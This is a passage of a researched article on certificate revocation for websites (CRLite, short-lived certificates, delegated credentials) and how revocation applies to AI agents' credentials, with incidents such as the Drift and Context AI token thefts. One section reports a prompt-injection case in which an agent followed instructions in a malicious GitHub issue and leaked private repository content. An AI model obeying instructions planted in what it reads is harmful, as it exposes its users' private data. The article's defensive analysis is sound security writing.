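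Schanck thinks a fault lasting a limited time is more likely. Suppose the issuer creates two million certificates a day and has to revoke a week's worth, or 14 million. CRLite would need roughly 10 MB for them if it divided certificates only by issuer. Dividing by expiry date as well would group the affected certificates together. The issuer's share would then be 2.24 MB if half of that week's certificates were revoked, and 0.27 MB if all of them were.

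The Heartbleed revocations would have been harder to compress because they involved many issuers and certificates of every age. If the revoked share rose to its Heartbleed peak of nearly 11%, covering the 903 million certificates known in October 2024 would take about 56 MB without dividing them into groups. Dividing them would help, but owners' decisions about whether to revoke did not follow clear group boundaries. Mozilla says it is developing better ways to group mass revocations. Wilson told the CA/Browser Forum that he proposed clearer reason codes because of mass revocation. If most of the revocations in such an event were administrative, Firefox might be able to leave those out.

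### Delays, new certificates and dependence on Mozilla

CRLite cannot include a revocation until the CA publishes it. The Forum's deadlines allow the CA up to 48 hours to do so after it receives evidence of a stolen key, and Mozilla's next update may be another 12 hours away. The revocation window can therefore last two and a half days, plus the time Mozilla takes to fetch the CRL and Firefox takes to fetch the update. That is far shorter than the eleven days possible with a saved CRL or OCSP answer, but still long enough for an attacker to use a stolen key.

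New certificates have a separate gap. Log operators usually promise to publish a certificate within 24 hours, so Mozilla cannot be sure it knows all those from the latest day. Firefox compares the log timestamps that come with a certificate against the period CRLite's files cover, and treats the certificate as unknown if it is too recent. Schanck believes most of the uncovered public certificates are too recent in this way. The gap matters because certificates are most likely to be revoked soon after they are issued. If a CA gives an attacker a certificate for someone else's site and revokes it an hour later, CRLite cannot help until its files cover that day. A change to the log format would let Firefox tell exactly which entries Mozilla had read and close most of this gap.

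If a log breaks its promise, Firefox may assume that Mozilla has seen a certificate that Mozilla has not seen. The guarantee against false positives does not cover that certificate, so Firefox could block a genuine site. With the six columns in the earlier example, the chance of a false positive would be about 1 in 128. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a user reported the opposite error, in which CRLite accepted a revoked certificate that OCSP had detected. A later update fixed the error.

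Firefox users also rely on Mozilla to compile the files honestly. A mistake or deliberate change could make a valid certificate appear revoked, or hide a revocation. Larisch and colleagues proposed publishing signed records, about 200 GB in their prototype, so that anyone could check each file. Mozilla has released the software it uses, and the certificate logs and CRLs are public, so an outsider could rebuild the files and compare them with Mozilla's. Outsiders cannot check Chrome's list this way because Google keeps its selection process secret. Users of either browser already trust its maker to choose which CAs it accepts, so receiving revocations from the same company does not add a new party to trust.

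CRLite still protects only a small share of web users. Huston puts Chrome's market share at 80%, and Mozilla said in August 2025 that no other browser had a comparable system. Email programs and other software that lost OCSP can use Mozilla's free code, but someone has to build it in and keep sending the CRLite files to each program. The user who tested Firefox 138 found no CRLite files in Thunderbird 138, Mozilla's email program.

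## What do short-lived certificates gain and cost?

CRLs, OCSP, stapling and CRLite all require the browser to obtain something besides the certificate, but the expiry date is already in the certificate, and browsers check it on every connection. In 2011, after finding that browsers mostly ignored failed revocation checks, Langley suggested on ImperialViolet that certificates should last only a few days and that the web should "forget about revocation altogether". The owner or the CA would cancel a certificate by no longer renewing it.

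Under his proposal, a server would regularly download a fresh certificate, which could contain the same key as the old one. Browsers would not check for revocation, and CAs would not have to run status services large enough to withstand attacks. A CA could be offline for six hours without anyone noticing, because every server would still have a valid certificate; only an outage lasting days would cause trouble.

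Since then, the CA/Browser Forum has shortened the maximum lifetime of all web certificates, and some CAs now offer certificates that last about six days.

### The schedule from 398 to 47 days

The Forum approved its current schedule in April 2025. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, five abstaining and none against. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. The ballot also shortened the time for which a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. The CA/Browser Forum's requirements set out the steps:

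| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of a domain check | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column shows how old a domain check can be when the last certificate based on it expires. Under the present limits, a CA could check a domain today and, without checking again, issue a certificate 200 days later that is valid for another 200 days. The domain might have had a new owner for most of those 400 days.

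Like Huston, the ballot's proposers treated a certificate as a dated statement that becomes less reliable as it ages. A shorter lifetime limits the damage from a bad certificate even if nobody notices or acts on the problem. The proposers pointed out that CAs do not always revoke certificates on time, even when it is clear which ones they must revoke, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The response to Heartbleed supports their argument. They also wanted the web to be able to replace a weak cryptographic algorithm quickly.

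Let's Encrypt will move slightly ahead of the Forum's schedule. Its parent organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), published the dates in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. Subscribers have been able to choose 45-day certificates since 13 May 2026. The default lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 on 16 February 2028. By then, Let's Encrypt will reuse a domain check for only seven hours, down from 30 days at the time of the announcement.

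### Has anyone done what Langley proposed?

McPherrin (2026) announced on 15 January, in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, that Let's Encrypt had opened six-day certificates to all its subscribers. They last 160 hours, or six days and 16 hours. Helme obtained one in November 2025, before the general release, and reports that Google Trust Services offers six-day certificates too. Yet Huston quoted Langley's proposal in an April 2026 article for APNIC and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had carried it out in the 15 years since.

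Huston is closer to the truth about what websites use. Six-day certificates are optional, and McPherrin wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt requires the six-day lifetime only for certificates that identify a server by its IP address, because addresses change hands more often than domain names. In July 2026, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. Any site that can renew automatically can adopt Langley's proposal, but most sites have not.

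The Forum's exemption for certificates lasting seven days or less allows the second half of his proposal, which was to do without revocation. These certificates also don't need to contain a CRL address. When the CA/Browser Forum introduced the exemption in 2023, it set the limit at ten days to match the longest time a CRL or OCSP response could remain valid. A browser relying on a saved CRL or OCSP response might not have learned of a revocation before such a certificate expired anyway. CAs may still revoke short-lived certificates. ISRG reported that Let's Encrypt issued its first one to itself and revoked it immediately to observe the certificate's whole life cycle.

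### How long can a thief use a stolen key?

A simple model shows when a shorter lifetime helps. Suppose that a certificate lasts *L* days and that its owner discovers, at a random moment during that time, that someone has stolen the key. Without revocation, the thief can use the certificate until it expires, which on average leaves:

*L*/2 days

Now suppose that the owner has the certificate revoked, and that the last browser stops accepting it *R* days after the discovery, where *R* is no longer than *L*. There is a probability of *R*/*L* that the certificate has less than *R* days left. In that case it expires before the revocation takes full effect, after *R*/2 days on average. Otherwise the thief has the full *R* days. The mean exposure is:

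(*R*/*L*) × (*R*/2) + (1 − *R*/*L*) × *R* = *R* − *R*²/(2*L*)

The table uses an *R* of four days, between the two and a half days possible with CRLite and the eleven possible with a saved CRL. The last column assumes that owners revoke in only 14% of cases, the share of vulnerable certificates they had revoked 16 weeks after Heartbleed. In the other 86%, the thief can use the certificate until it expires.

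| Lifetime | Mean exposure without revocation | With revocation in every case | With revocation in 14% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | 3.98 days | 171.7 days |
| 200 days | 100 days | 3.96 days | 86.6 days |
| 100 days | 50 days | 3.92 days | 43.5 days |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 3.83 days | 20.7 days |
| 6 days | 3 days | 2.67 days | 3.0 days |

If revocation always worked within four days, reducing the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 would shorten the time a compromised certificate stays usable by less than four hours on average. If revocation worked as rarely as it did after Heartbleed, the same reduction would shorten that time by about five months. The case for shorter lifetimes therefore depends almost entirely on how often revocation fails.

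Revoking a six-day certificate reduces the mean exposure only from 3 days to 2.67, or by eight hours. That supports the Forum's exemption, but the result depends on revocation being slow. If revocation took two and a half days, it would reduce the mean exposure to just under two days, so Firefox users could still benefit from it.

The most important assumption is that a thief who has copied the key cannot persuade a CA to issue another certificate. The owner is also assumed to stop using the stolen key. Langley was right that the key need not change every few days, as long as nobody has stolen it. Changing the key at each renewal is safer because it also cuts off a thief the owner never noticed, provided the thief no longer has access to the server. The protection from an AI agent's short-lived access token likewise depends on the thief being unable to renew it.

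The model also covers only the time after the owner discovers the theft. The thief may already have had the key for months by then, as was possible with Heartbleed.

Finally, the model assumes that a certificate is equally likely to have any amount of time left. But sites with automatic renewal replace their certificates early. A site that replaces its 90-day certificate after 60 days always has between 30 and 90 days left, so the average is 60 days rather than the model's 45. For a 160-hour certificate replaced halfway through, the average is five days. These sites get less protection from expiry than the table shows, although 160-hour certificates still give far more than 90-day ones.

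### What if an attack takes only minutes?

Huston doubts that shortening certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 improves security much. He argues that attackers now finish their work in minutes or hours, so 45 days is "pretty much the equivalent of 90 days", and even seven days is probably no better than 45.

He is right about a single fast attack, which even a six-day certificate is unlikely to stop. Suppose a thief starts using a stolen key at a random moment and needs one hour. The chance that the certificate expires during that hour is 1 in 2,160 for a 90-day certificate, 1 in 1,080 for a 45-day certificate and 1 in 160 for a six-day one.

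But a thief can use a stolen key more than once. The thief in the café can reach only the bank customers on that network, and the certificate must still be valid the following week for the thief to attack other customers elsewhere. Halving the certificate's lifetime roughly halves the time available for these later attacks. Huston's objection is strongest when the first victim is enough, for example if an administrator enters a password that gives the attacker control of the whole site.

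Shorter lifetimes also help the revocation system, which is one of the reasons Let's Encrypt gave for the change. If CAs revoke the same number of certificates each day, at random points in the certificates' lifetimes, halving those lifetimes halves the number of entries on the CRLs.

CRLite would gain in another way. Schanck explains that its occasional full files exist only to limit how many of the smaller updates the browser has to keep and search. A browser could instead keep all the updates issued within one maximum certificate lifetime, since any older revocation would concern a certificate that had already expired. With a 398-day maximum and an update every six hours, that would mean searching almost 1,600 files. With a 90-day maximum it would be 360, which would take about 3.6 milliseconds at the speed Schanck measured. He believes that Mozilla could then stop sending full files altogether:

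4 updates a day × 26.8 kB ≈ 107 kB a day

That compares with 493 kB a day for the arrangement Mozilla used when he wrote, which also updated every six hours. With the compression Firefox supported at the time, the download would be about twice as large. The Forum's schedule has no 90-day step, but its 100-day step is close. Once the last 200-day certificates expire, around the end of September 2027, no valid web certificate will have a lifetime of more than 100 days.

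### Dependence on automatic renewal

Browsers refuse an expired certificate whether the owner let it expire on purpose or forgot to renew it. Short lifetimes therefore provide the hard-fail behavior that Must-Staple was supposed to provide, and they work in every browser instead of only in Firefox. But a site also becomes unavailable if its certificate renewal fails.

Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day certificate lifetime when it began in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. It now advises against renewing by hand. Even automated sites can have trouble if their software renews on a fixed schedule. A program that renews every 60 days works with 90-day certificates, but will have only four days to spare when the default falls to 64 days. With 45-day certificates, the site's certificate would be expired for 15 of every 60 days.

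Expired certificates are already a common cause of outages. Encryption Consulting cites a DigiCert survey in which 45% of organisations had certificate-related downtime in the past year, and 37.5% had traced an outage to an expired certificate. DigiCert sells software for managing certificates, so it has an interest in the result. The figures also don't show how many affected organisations renewed certificates by hand.

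TWCA, a Taiwanese CA, abstained from the 2025 vote because of this problem. In its voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic. It feared that websites unable to automate "might abandon HTTPS in favor of HTTP". Browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one with an expired certificate, which would give site owners a reason to switch. Visitors to a site that gave up HTTPS would be worse off than visitors to one with a long-lived certificate.

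Some organisations could not replace their certificates so often. The ballot's proposers argued that every owner should already be able to replace a certificate within a day, because the rules have always allowed for one to be revoked within 24 hours. They admitted that many owners had never managed their certificates that way. If shorter lifetimes force these owners to automate, mass revocations should also become less disruptive, as they were for HARICA's automated subscribers in July 2026.

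### How long can the issuer be offline?

A server with a short-lived certificate has to reach its CA more often, and has less time to keep trying if the CA is unavailable. Certbot, a free renewal program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, maintains certificates for more than 31 million websites. According to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*, it renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime remains, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. These rules determine how long an outage a site can survive:

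| Certificate lifetime | Time left when renewal starts | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | about 6 |
| 45 days | 15 days | about 12 |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | about 110 |

Encryption Consulting reports that on 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because of a fault in some new intermediate certificates. Sites with six-day certificates could tolerate that if their software kept trying to renew. Langley's estimate was therefore about right for the certificates that now exist. If Let's Encrypt were offline for longer, the first sites with six-day certificates would start to fail after 80 hours. If their renewal times were evenly spread, half would have failed after 120 hours and all after 160. Sites with 90-day certificates would have a month before the first failures.

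This is still a much weaker dependence than hard-fail OCSP would have created, since that could have made sites unavailable within minutes.

The CA also has more work, because a site that moves from 90-day to six-day certificates requests 18 times as many. Huston doubts that the existing CAs, whose systems developed around certificates lasting years, could cope with lifetimes of hours or a few days. Let's Encrypt has shown that a large CA can offer six-day certificates, but not yet that it could issue them to everyone. Huston would prefer to put websites' public keys directly in the DNS, using an existing standard called DANE. The time limits on DNS records would then replace expiry dates, and no CA would have to issue anything.

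### Thieves who can pass a domain check

An attacker who has broken into the web server or the DNS account can pass a CA's domain check and so keep obtaining new certificates without the owner's key.

The owner's choice of a six-day certificate does not limit this thief, who can ask another CA for the longest lifetime it offers. Only the Forum's maximum applies to both the owner and the thief. If the owner regains control of the domain but does not notice a certificate that the thief obtained just beforehand, that certificate could remain valid for up to 200 days under the present rules and up to 47 days from March 2029. The limit on reusing domain checks also matters, because a CA that reused its earlier check might issue the thief more certificates after the owner had regained control.

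Owners will soon have a better way to prevent this. A domain's CAA record can name the customer account that may request certificates, as well as the permitted CAs. CAs must obey the account restriction from 15 March 2027. It should stop a thief who controls the web server but not the DNS, since the thief would use a different account.

Automatic renewal adds a risk because the renewal software needs continuing access to the web server or the DNS. Let's Encrypt has been working on a method, DNS-PERSIST-01, that removes this need by having the owner set up one lasting DNS record. It would also help the forum user whose DNS changes took two weeks to spread. But anyone who stole the key to the owner's Let's Encrypt account could keep requesting certificates for the domain until the record was removed.

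### Delegated credentials

A content delivery network's servers have to prove that they may act for a website when they answer its visitors. Chuat and colleagues, in *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019), observe that TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, had no built-in way for a website's owner to delegate this authority, so owners increasingly shared their private keys with other companies. A break-in at any of those companies could expose a key that an attacker could use until the certificate expired.

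Delegated credentials, which later became a TLS standard, let the owner authorise a separate key for a short time:

1. The owner obtains an ordinary certificate with a mark that permits delegation, and keeps its private key on a well-protected machine.
2. A server at the delivery network creates its own key pair and sends the public key to the owner.
3. The owner uses the certificate's private key to sign the server's public key and an expiry time, which is normally no more than seven days away.
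4. When a browser that supports the method connects, the server sends both the certificate and the signed credential, and proves that it has the matching delegated key.
5. The browser verifies the certificate as usual, then checks the owner's signature and the expiry time.

The owner can replace the delegated key every day without contacting the CA or going through a new domain check, so a CA outage does not interrupt these renewals. To withdraw a server's authority, the owner stops signing credentials for it. This arrangement also meets the main assumption of the exposure model, because someone who breaks into the delivery network's server gets a key that soon expires but not the key needed to renew it.

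The certificate remains a long-lived credential. If a thief steals its private key, the thief can sign new delegated credentials until the certificate expires or browsers learn that the CA has revoked it. Chuat and colleagues therefore recommend combining short-lived delegation with a suitable revocation system. A browser that does not recognise delegated credentials also still needs a server that can use the certificate's own key, so the delivery network must keep a copy of that key or ask a machine that holds it to sign each new connection.

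## How does an agent's credential differ from a website's certificate?

An ordinary certificate only shows which site a visitor has reached, while most agent credentials let a program act for someone else. The web's delegated credentials are similar, in that a website's owner uses one to let another company's server act for the site for a few days. This and several other differences between ordinary certificates and agent credentials make revocation easier for agents in some ways and harder in others.

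| | Website's certificate | Agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Which domain name a key belongs to | Often what the holder may do |
| Who checks it | Billions of browsers and other programs | Often a known set of gateways |
| What a thief needs | The private key and a position on the victim's network path | For a bearer token, only the token |
| Usual danger | Someone other than the owner has the key | A thief, or the genuine agent after an error or manipulated input |
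| Passing authority on | Unusual | Common, to other agents and to queued jobs |
| What a status query reveals | A person's browsing, to the CA | An organisation's activity, to the issuer |

### Identity and permission

A bank's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the bank, whereas an agent's token might let whoever presents it read one mailbox until noon, without identifying the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of agent credential and concludes that none is enough alone. A workload certificate, for example, identifies a running process but not the person or task it is working for. The paper describes API key revocation as manual and irregular, and workload credentials as short-lived and easy to replace.

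Someone who revokes an agent's access may want to withdraw only one of its permissions, or to stop one agent while others keep running. That requires separate credentials, but Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. If five agents share one API key, revoking it to stop one also cuts off the other four. Similarly, revoking the certificate for GoDaddy's signing key in 2013 would have disabled a quarter of HTTPS sites.

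A company may also need to suspend an agent's credential temporarily, which is not possible with a web certificate. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent's identity should have four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. The company could then suspend an agent that behaves oddly, investigate, and restore its access if nothing is wrong.

### Who has to learn of a revocation?

A CA cannot predict which browsers will encounter a certificate, so every browser must be able to find out if it is revoked. A company that issues tokens for its own customer database knows which gateway checks them and can send each revocation straight there.

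The number of agents is not an obstacle in itself. Suppose that a mail service accepts one grant from each of 10 million accounts, and that 1% of the grants are revoked. By the entropy formula used for CRLite, the service would need at least:

10 million × *H*(0.01) ÷ 8 ≈ 101,000 bytes

This is about a fortieth of the full file that Firefox downloaded in August 2025. The issuer also has a complete record of its own grants, so it does not need public logs to build the list.

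The number of places that accept the credentials matters more. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and many organisations can run copies of the same tool. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have:

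- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can withdraw access throughout the system.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment and a set of rules, but none can act on the whole system alone.
- In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

Delivery is therefore easiest inside one organisation. A supplier that accepts another company's agents has to agree with that company on how it will receive revocations. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn of revocations as an unresolved question. In open environments, an issuer may not know who accepts its signed grants. This is similar to the web's problem, except that there are no browser makers to collect revocations and send them to everyone.

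### Bearer tokens

Most API keys and OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A thief who steals a bank's private key still has to get between the bank and its customer to use it. Someone who copies an agent's bearer token can use it from home, even when the agent isn't running.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A separate survey found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for such servers on public GitHub pages, including 2,117 that still worked. Thieves can also use agents to find secrets, as in a 2025 attack on the Nx software package. Malicious versions of the package ran AI tools already installed on developers' computers to search for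 secrets, and collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

Bearer tokens are easier to steal and use than a website's key, but a status check can work better against the thief. The token thief usually doesn't control the connection between the gateway and the issuer, so they can't block the query as the café thief could. In the earlier formula for soft-fail checks, 0.9 × (1 − *b*), the share *b* of attackers who can block the query would be close to zero. This helps only if the gateway makes the check.

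An issuer can also bind a token to a private key held by the agent. With an OAuth extension called DPoP, the agent must prove it holds that key whenever it uses the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. Website certificates have always had this protection. It is weak if the agent's key is stored in a file beside the token, because a thief can copy both. Ganesan proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, but has not built the full system. He notes that OAuth 2.1 and the Model Context Protocol still use bearer tokens by default.

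### How long did stolen tokens keep working?

Two thefts from companies that held tokens for their users show what can delay revocation. The first involved Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to their Salesforce customer records. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift* (2025) summarises the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and also broke into Drift's cloud environment and stole its customers' OAuth tokens.

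The attacker used the tokens to copy Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, according to TechNadu's *Salesloft Breach Exploits OAuth Tokens for Salesforce Data Theft Campaign*. Salesloft revoked all active Drift access and refresh tokens for the Salesforce connection on 20 August, two days after the reported copying ended. By then, the stolen tokens had worked for at least 12 days. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped the attacker, who could use the stolen refresh tokens to get new access tokens.

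Salesloft first said that customers who did not use the Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Investigators thus took eight days after the main revocation to establish that other tokens also needed revoking.

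Revoking the tokens could not undo everything the attacker had gained from them. *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that the attacker searched the copied records for passwords and API keys, which keep working until their owners replace them. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the attacker kept a separate identity as a way back in if someone revoked the tokens.

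The second theft began at Context AI, whose consumer product let AI agents act in users' other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, says that the company found and stopped an intruder in its cloud environment in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the environment. It learned only on 19 April, using information from the web hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens.

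One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer of Context AI. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account. From there, the attacker read customers' environment variables, the settings in which websites often keep database passwords and API keys. Vercel stored settings differently if customers had marked them as sensitive, and it told customers to replace the rest. It warned that the theft at Context AI might have affected hundreds of users in many organisations.

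The theft took place by the end of March, at least 19 days before Context AI recognised it. Neither company's statement gives a revocation date for the tokens, so the full revocation window is unknown. Shutting down the servers a token was stolen from does not cancel the token, because another company, here Google, decides whether to accept it. Website owners made a similar mistake after Heartbleed when they repaired OpenSSL but left the old certificates valid. Context AI's mistake is more excusable, because it did not yet know that the intruder had taken any tokens.

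Withdrawing the tokens in the Drift case was much easier than revoking certificates after Heartbleed, because one company could cancel all its customers' Salesforce tokens in a day. After Heartbleed, each certificate owner had to act, and 86% of the vulnerable certificates were still unrevoked after 16 weeks. In the Drift case, discovering the theft and working out which tokens it covered took longer than withdrawing them. Faster delivery of revocations to gateways would have saved little of that time. These are only two cases, and thefts that nobody has discovered have no revocation date.

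### When the genuine agent is the problem

An agent can also misuse a credential that nobody has stolen. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious issue (a problem report) in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue and followed its instructions, copying material from private repositories into a public page. The token it used covered every repository the agent's user could reach.

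A stronger proof of identity would not have prevented this, because the right agent was using its own token. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Otsuka and colleagues point out that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since even identical inputs can produce different outputs.

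There are therefore more reasons to revoke an agent's access than a website's certificate. Besides leaked credentials, Surapani and colleagues list the end of a task, a cancelled workflow, a changed prompt or model, corrupted memory, unusual call patterns and the detection of injected hostile instructions. An agent's powers can also grow without a new credential. If a company approves an agent to read a calendar and later adds a payment tool to the same server, the old approval may cover more than anyone intended.

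Replacing an agent's credential also repairs less of the damage than replacing a website's certificate. After a key theft, the bank installs a new key and certificate, and customers can trust the site again. If hostile instructions are still in an agent's memory, a new token gives the same authority back to a manipulated agent. The company has to clean or replace the agent before restoring access. Limiting what each token permits would have helped more in the GitHub case, since the agent could have done little harm with a token for one public repository.

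### Delegated work and private queries

A website rarely delegates its authority except to companies that deliver its pages, while an agent may divide a task among several other agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) warns that these chains of delegation lack clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions at each step. Tasks can also outlast the first access token, so agents need a way to renew their access while they work.

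Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare a report, and the agent gives the document search to a second agent. The second agent calls the document store with a credential that identifies its own process but not the manager. If the manager later withdraws permission, the store cannot match that decision to the second agent's calls. Revocation has to apply to every grant made from the first one and to jobs already waiting in a queue. The closest case on the web is revoking a CA's certificate, but there the browser checks the chain of signatures, so it can identify which certificates depend on the revoked one.

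Checking an agent's status can also expose information, as OCSP exposed people's browsing. In token introspection, a gateway queries the issuer when a token is used to check that it is still valid. If a law firm's agents use tokens from an outside identity company, the company could learn from each query which service an agent is calling and when. A burst of queries from a merger database might reveal that a deal is under way.

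Privacy is a weaker objection to introspection inside one organisation than it was to OCSP on the public web, because a firm that issues its own tokens learns only about its own agents and may want that record for audits. The objection still applies between organisations. A list downloaded in advance reveals less there because the issuer cannot see which entry a gateway looks up.

### Does the software that agents use check website certificates?

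Agents also rely on the certificates of the servers they connect to. A coding agent that downloads a file or calls an API often uses curl, a command-line program for transferring data, or a program written in Python or Go. If that software accepts a revoked certificate, the agent may connect to an impostor and send its bearer token along with the request. The impostor needs to intercept only that one connection, and can then use the token from anywhere.

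Most of this software did not check for revocation before late 2026. OpenSSL, which Python and many builds of curl use, verifies the chain of signatures but does not check by default whether a CA has revoked any certificate in it. The Linux news site LWN explains that OpenSSL includes tools for using CRLs and OCSP, but many programs do not use them. Ochtman, one of the developers now working on the problem, says in the talk *Upki* that applications remain exposed "many months" after someone discovers a compromised certificate.

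On 17 October 2026, a researcher showed browser makers that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates from the CA eMudhra were easy to guess. A normal key of this type is a number of up to 116 digits. The post *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the eight keys were all numbers below 256, and one was 4. Anyone who guessed one could create a certificate for any website.

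According to Jackson's incident page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates the same day, Apple on the 19th, and Microsoft on the 20th. The CA also revoked them, but many other programs never check revocation data and had to be updated. Go and certifi, a widely used Python package of trusted CA certificates, released updates. A fix for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, was still pending when Jackson compiled his list.

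Some of these programs could not reject the eight bad certificates without rejecting others too, so Ubuntu, a version of Linux, had to remove two root certificates that vouched for them. Canonical's *eMudhra CA compromise fixes available* warned that legitimate sites depending on those roots might become unreachable. Vercel told customers in its *Security Bulletins* to check any software they had installed that carried its own list of CAs.

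Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, predicted a cleanup "bigger than Heartbleed" because so many containers, devices and forgotten machines hold old lists. The Mac developer Howard Oakley, whom Tsai quotes alongside Valsorda, thought the compromise was not on the same scale. They may be talking about different things, since eight certificates can still require updates on a very large number of machines.

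CRLite has begun to reach this software through upki, a project that keeps a copy of Mozilla's compressed revocation data on the user's machine that any program can check. Ubuntu 26.10 includes upki in curl. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next*, reports that when Ubuntu's developers ran the same command on both releases, version 26.04 connected to a site with a revoked certificate and 26.10 refused.

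| Software in late 2026 | Checks revocation by default? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| curl for Windows | Yes | |
| curl on Ubuntu 26.10 | Yes, using CRLite data | |
| curl on Ubuntu 26.04 | No | Experimental preview of upki |
| curl, git and Python supplied by Apple for Macs | Not for CAs in their shared list | |
| Python on Linux, through OpenSSL | No | Ubuntu plans a check in OpenSSL for version 27.04 |
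| Go | No | Proposal to check by default in Go 1.28 |

The entry for Windows comes from a user's test in *Is there a CRL push infrastructure for Linux*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum. Ochtman says both macOS and Windows have a system service that solves the problem, but Apple says, in a notice Tsai quotes, that several command-line tools on Macs do not use that service. According to Krčmář's *macOS už nedůvěřuje certifikátům eMudhra ani v příkazové řádce*, Apple has since released updates that stop those tools from trusting the eMudhra certificates. The updates fix that one incident but do not add a general revocation check.

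Ubuntu's planned change to OpenSSL would have a much wider effect than the one to curl, because more than 1,000 Ubuntu packages use OpenSSL directly and most would gain the check without changing their own code. *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026) describes an experimental version that has been available since July. It also reports that a group representing large businesses voted for OpenSSL's developers to prioritize support.

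Even the new curl would probably not have caught the eMudhra certificates. The first release of upki covers revoked website certificates, and its developers plan to block compromised intermediates next. A certificate an attacker made with one of the guessed keys would also be missing from the public logs CRLite relies on, unless the attacker submitted it.

The new check also soft-fails, because curl still accepts revoked certificates until upki has downloaded its first set of data. After that, upki refreshes the data every six hours. On a laptop, the wait for the first download leaves a short gap after installation. But companies often run an agent in a new container, an isolated software environment that they delete when the task ends. If the container starts without revocation data and the agent finishes before the first download, none of the agent's connections are checked for revoked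 certificates.

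## How do proposed agent credential systems handle revocation?

Most of the revocation schemes proposed for agents resemble methods already tried on the web. A tool gateway can check each token with the issuer, download a list of revoked tokens, receive a message about each revocation, or rely on short-lived tokens. A newer scheme, heartbeat credentials, requires an agent to present recent proof that the agent in charge of it is still running.

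| Scheme for agents | Closest web design | Revocation window | When it needs the issuer | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token introspection | OCSP | Almost none, unless the gateway saves answers | At every check | Which token a gateway is checking, and when |
| Status list | CRL | Minutes or hours, depending on how long a gateway keeps the list | At each download | Which gateway downloads the list |
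| Pushed security events | CRLSet | The time to deliver and apply a message | At each revocation | Nothing about individual calls |
| Tokens lasting minutes | Short-lived certificates | Up to the token's lifetime | At each renewal | That the agent is still working |
| Heartbeat credentials | Must-Staple | Up to 40 seconds with the recommended settings | At set-up | Nothing about individual calls |

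### Token introspection

When an agent calls a tool, the gateway sends the agent's token to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. If the gateway does this for every call, it refuses every call the agent makes after the issuer records the revocation. An introspection answer reflects the issuer's records at the time of the query, whereas a CA can sign an OCSP answer days before a browser uses it. A gateway that saves each answer for 30 seconds makes fewer queries, but it may keep accepting a revoked token for up to 30 seconds.

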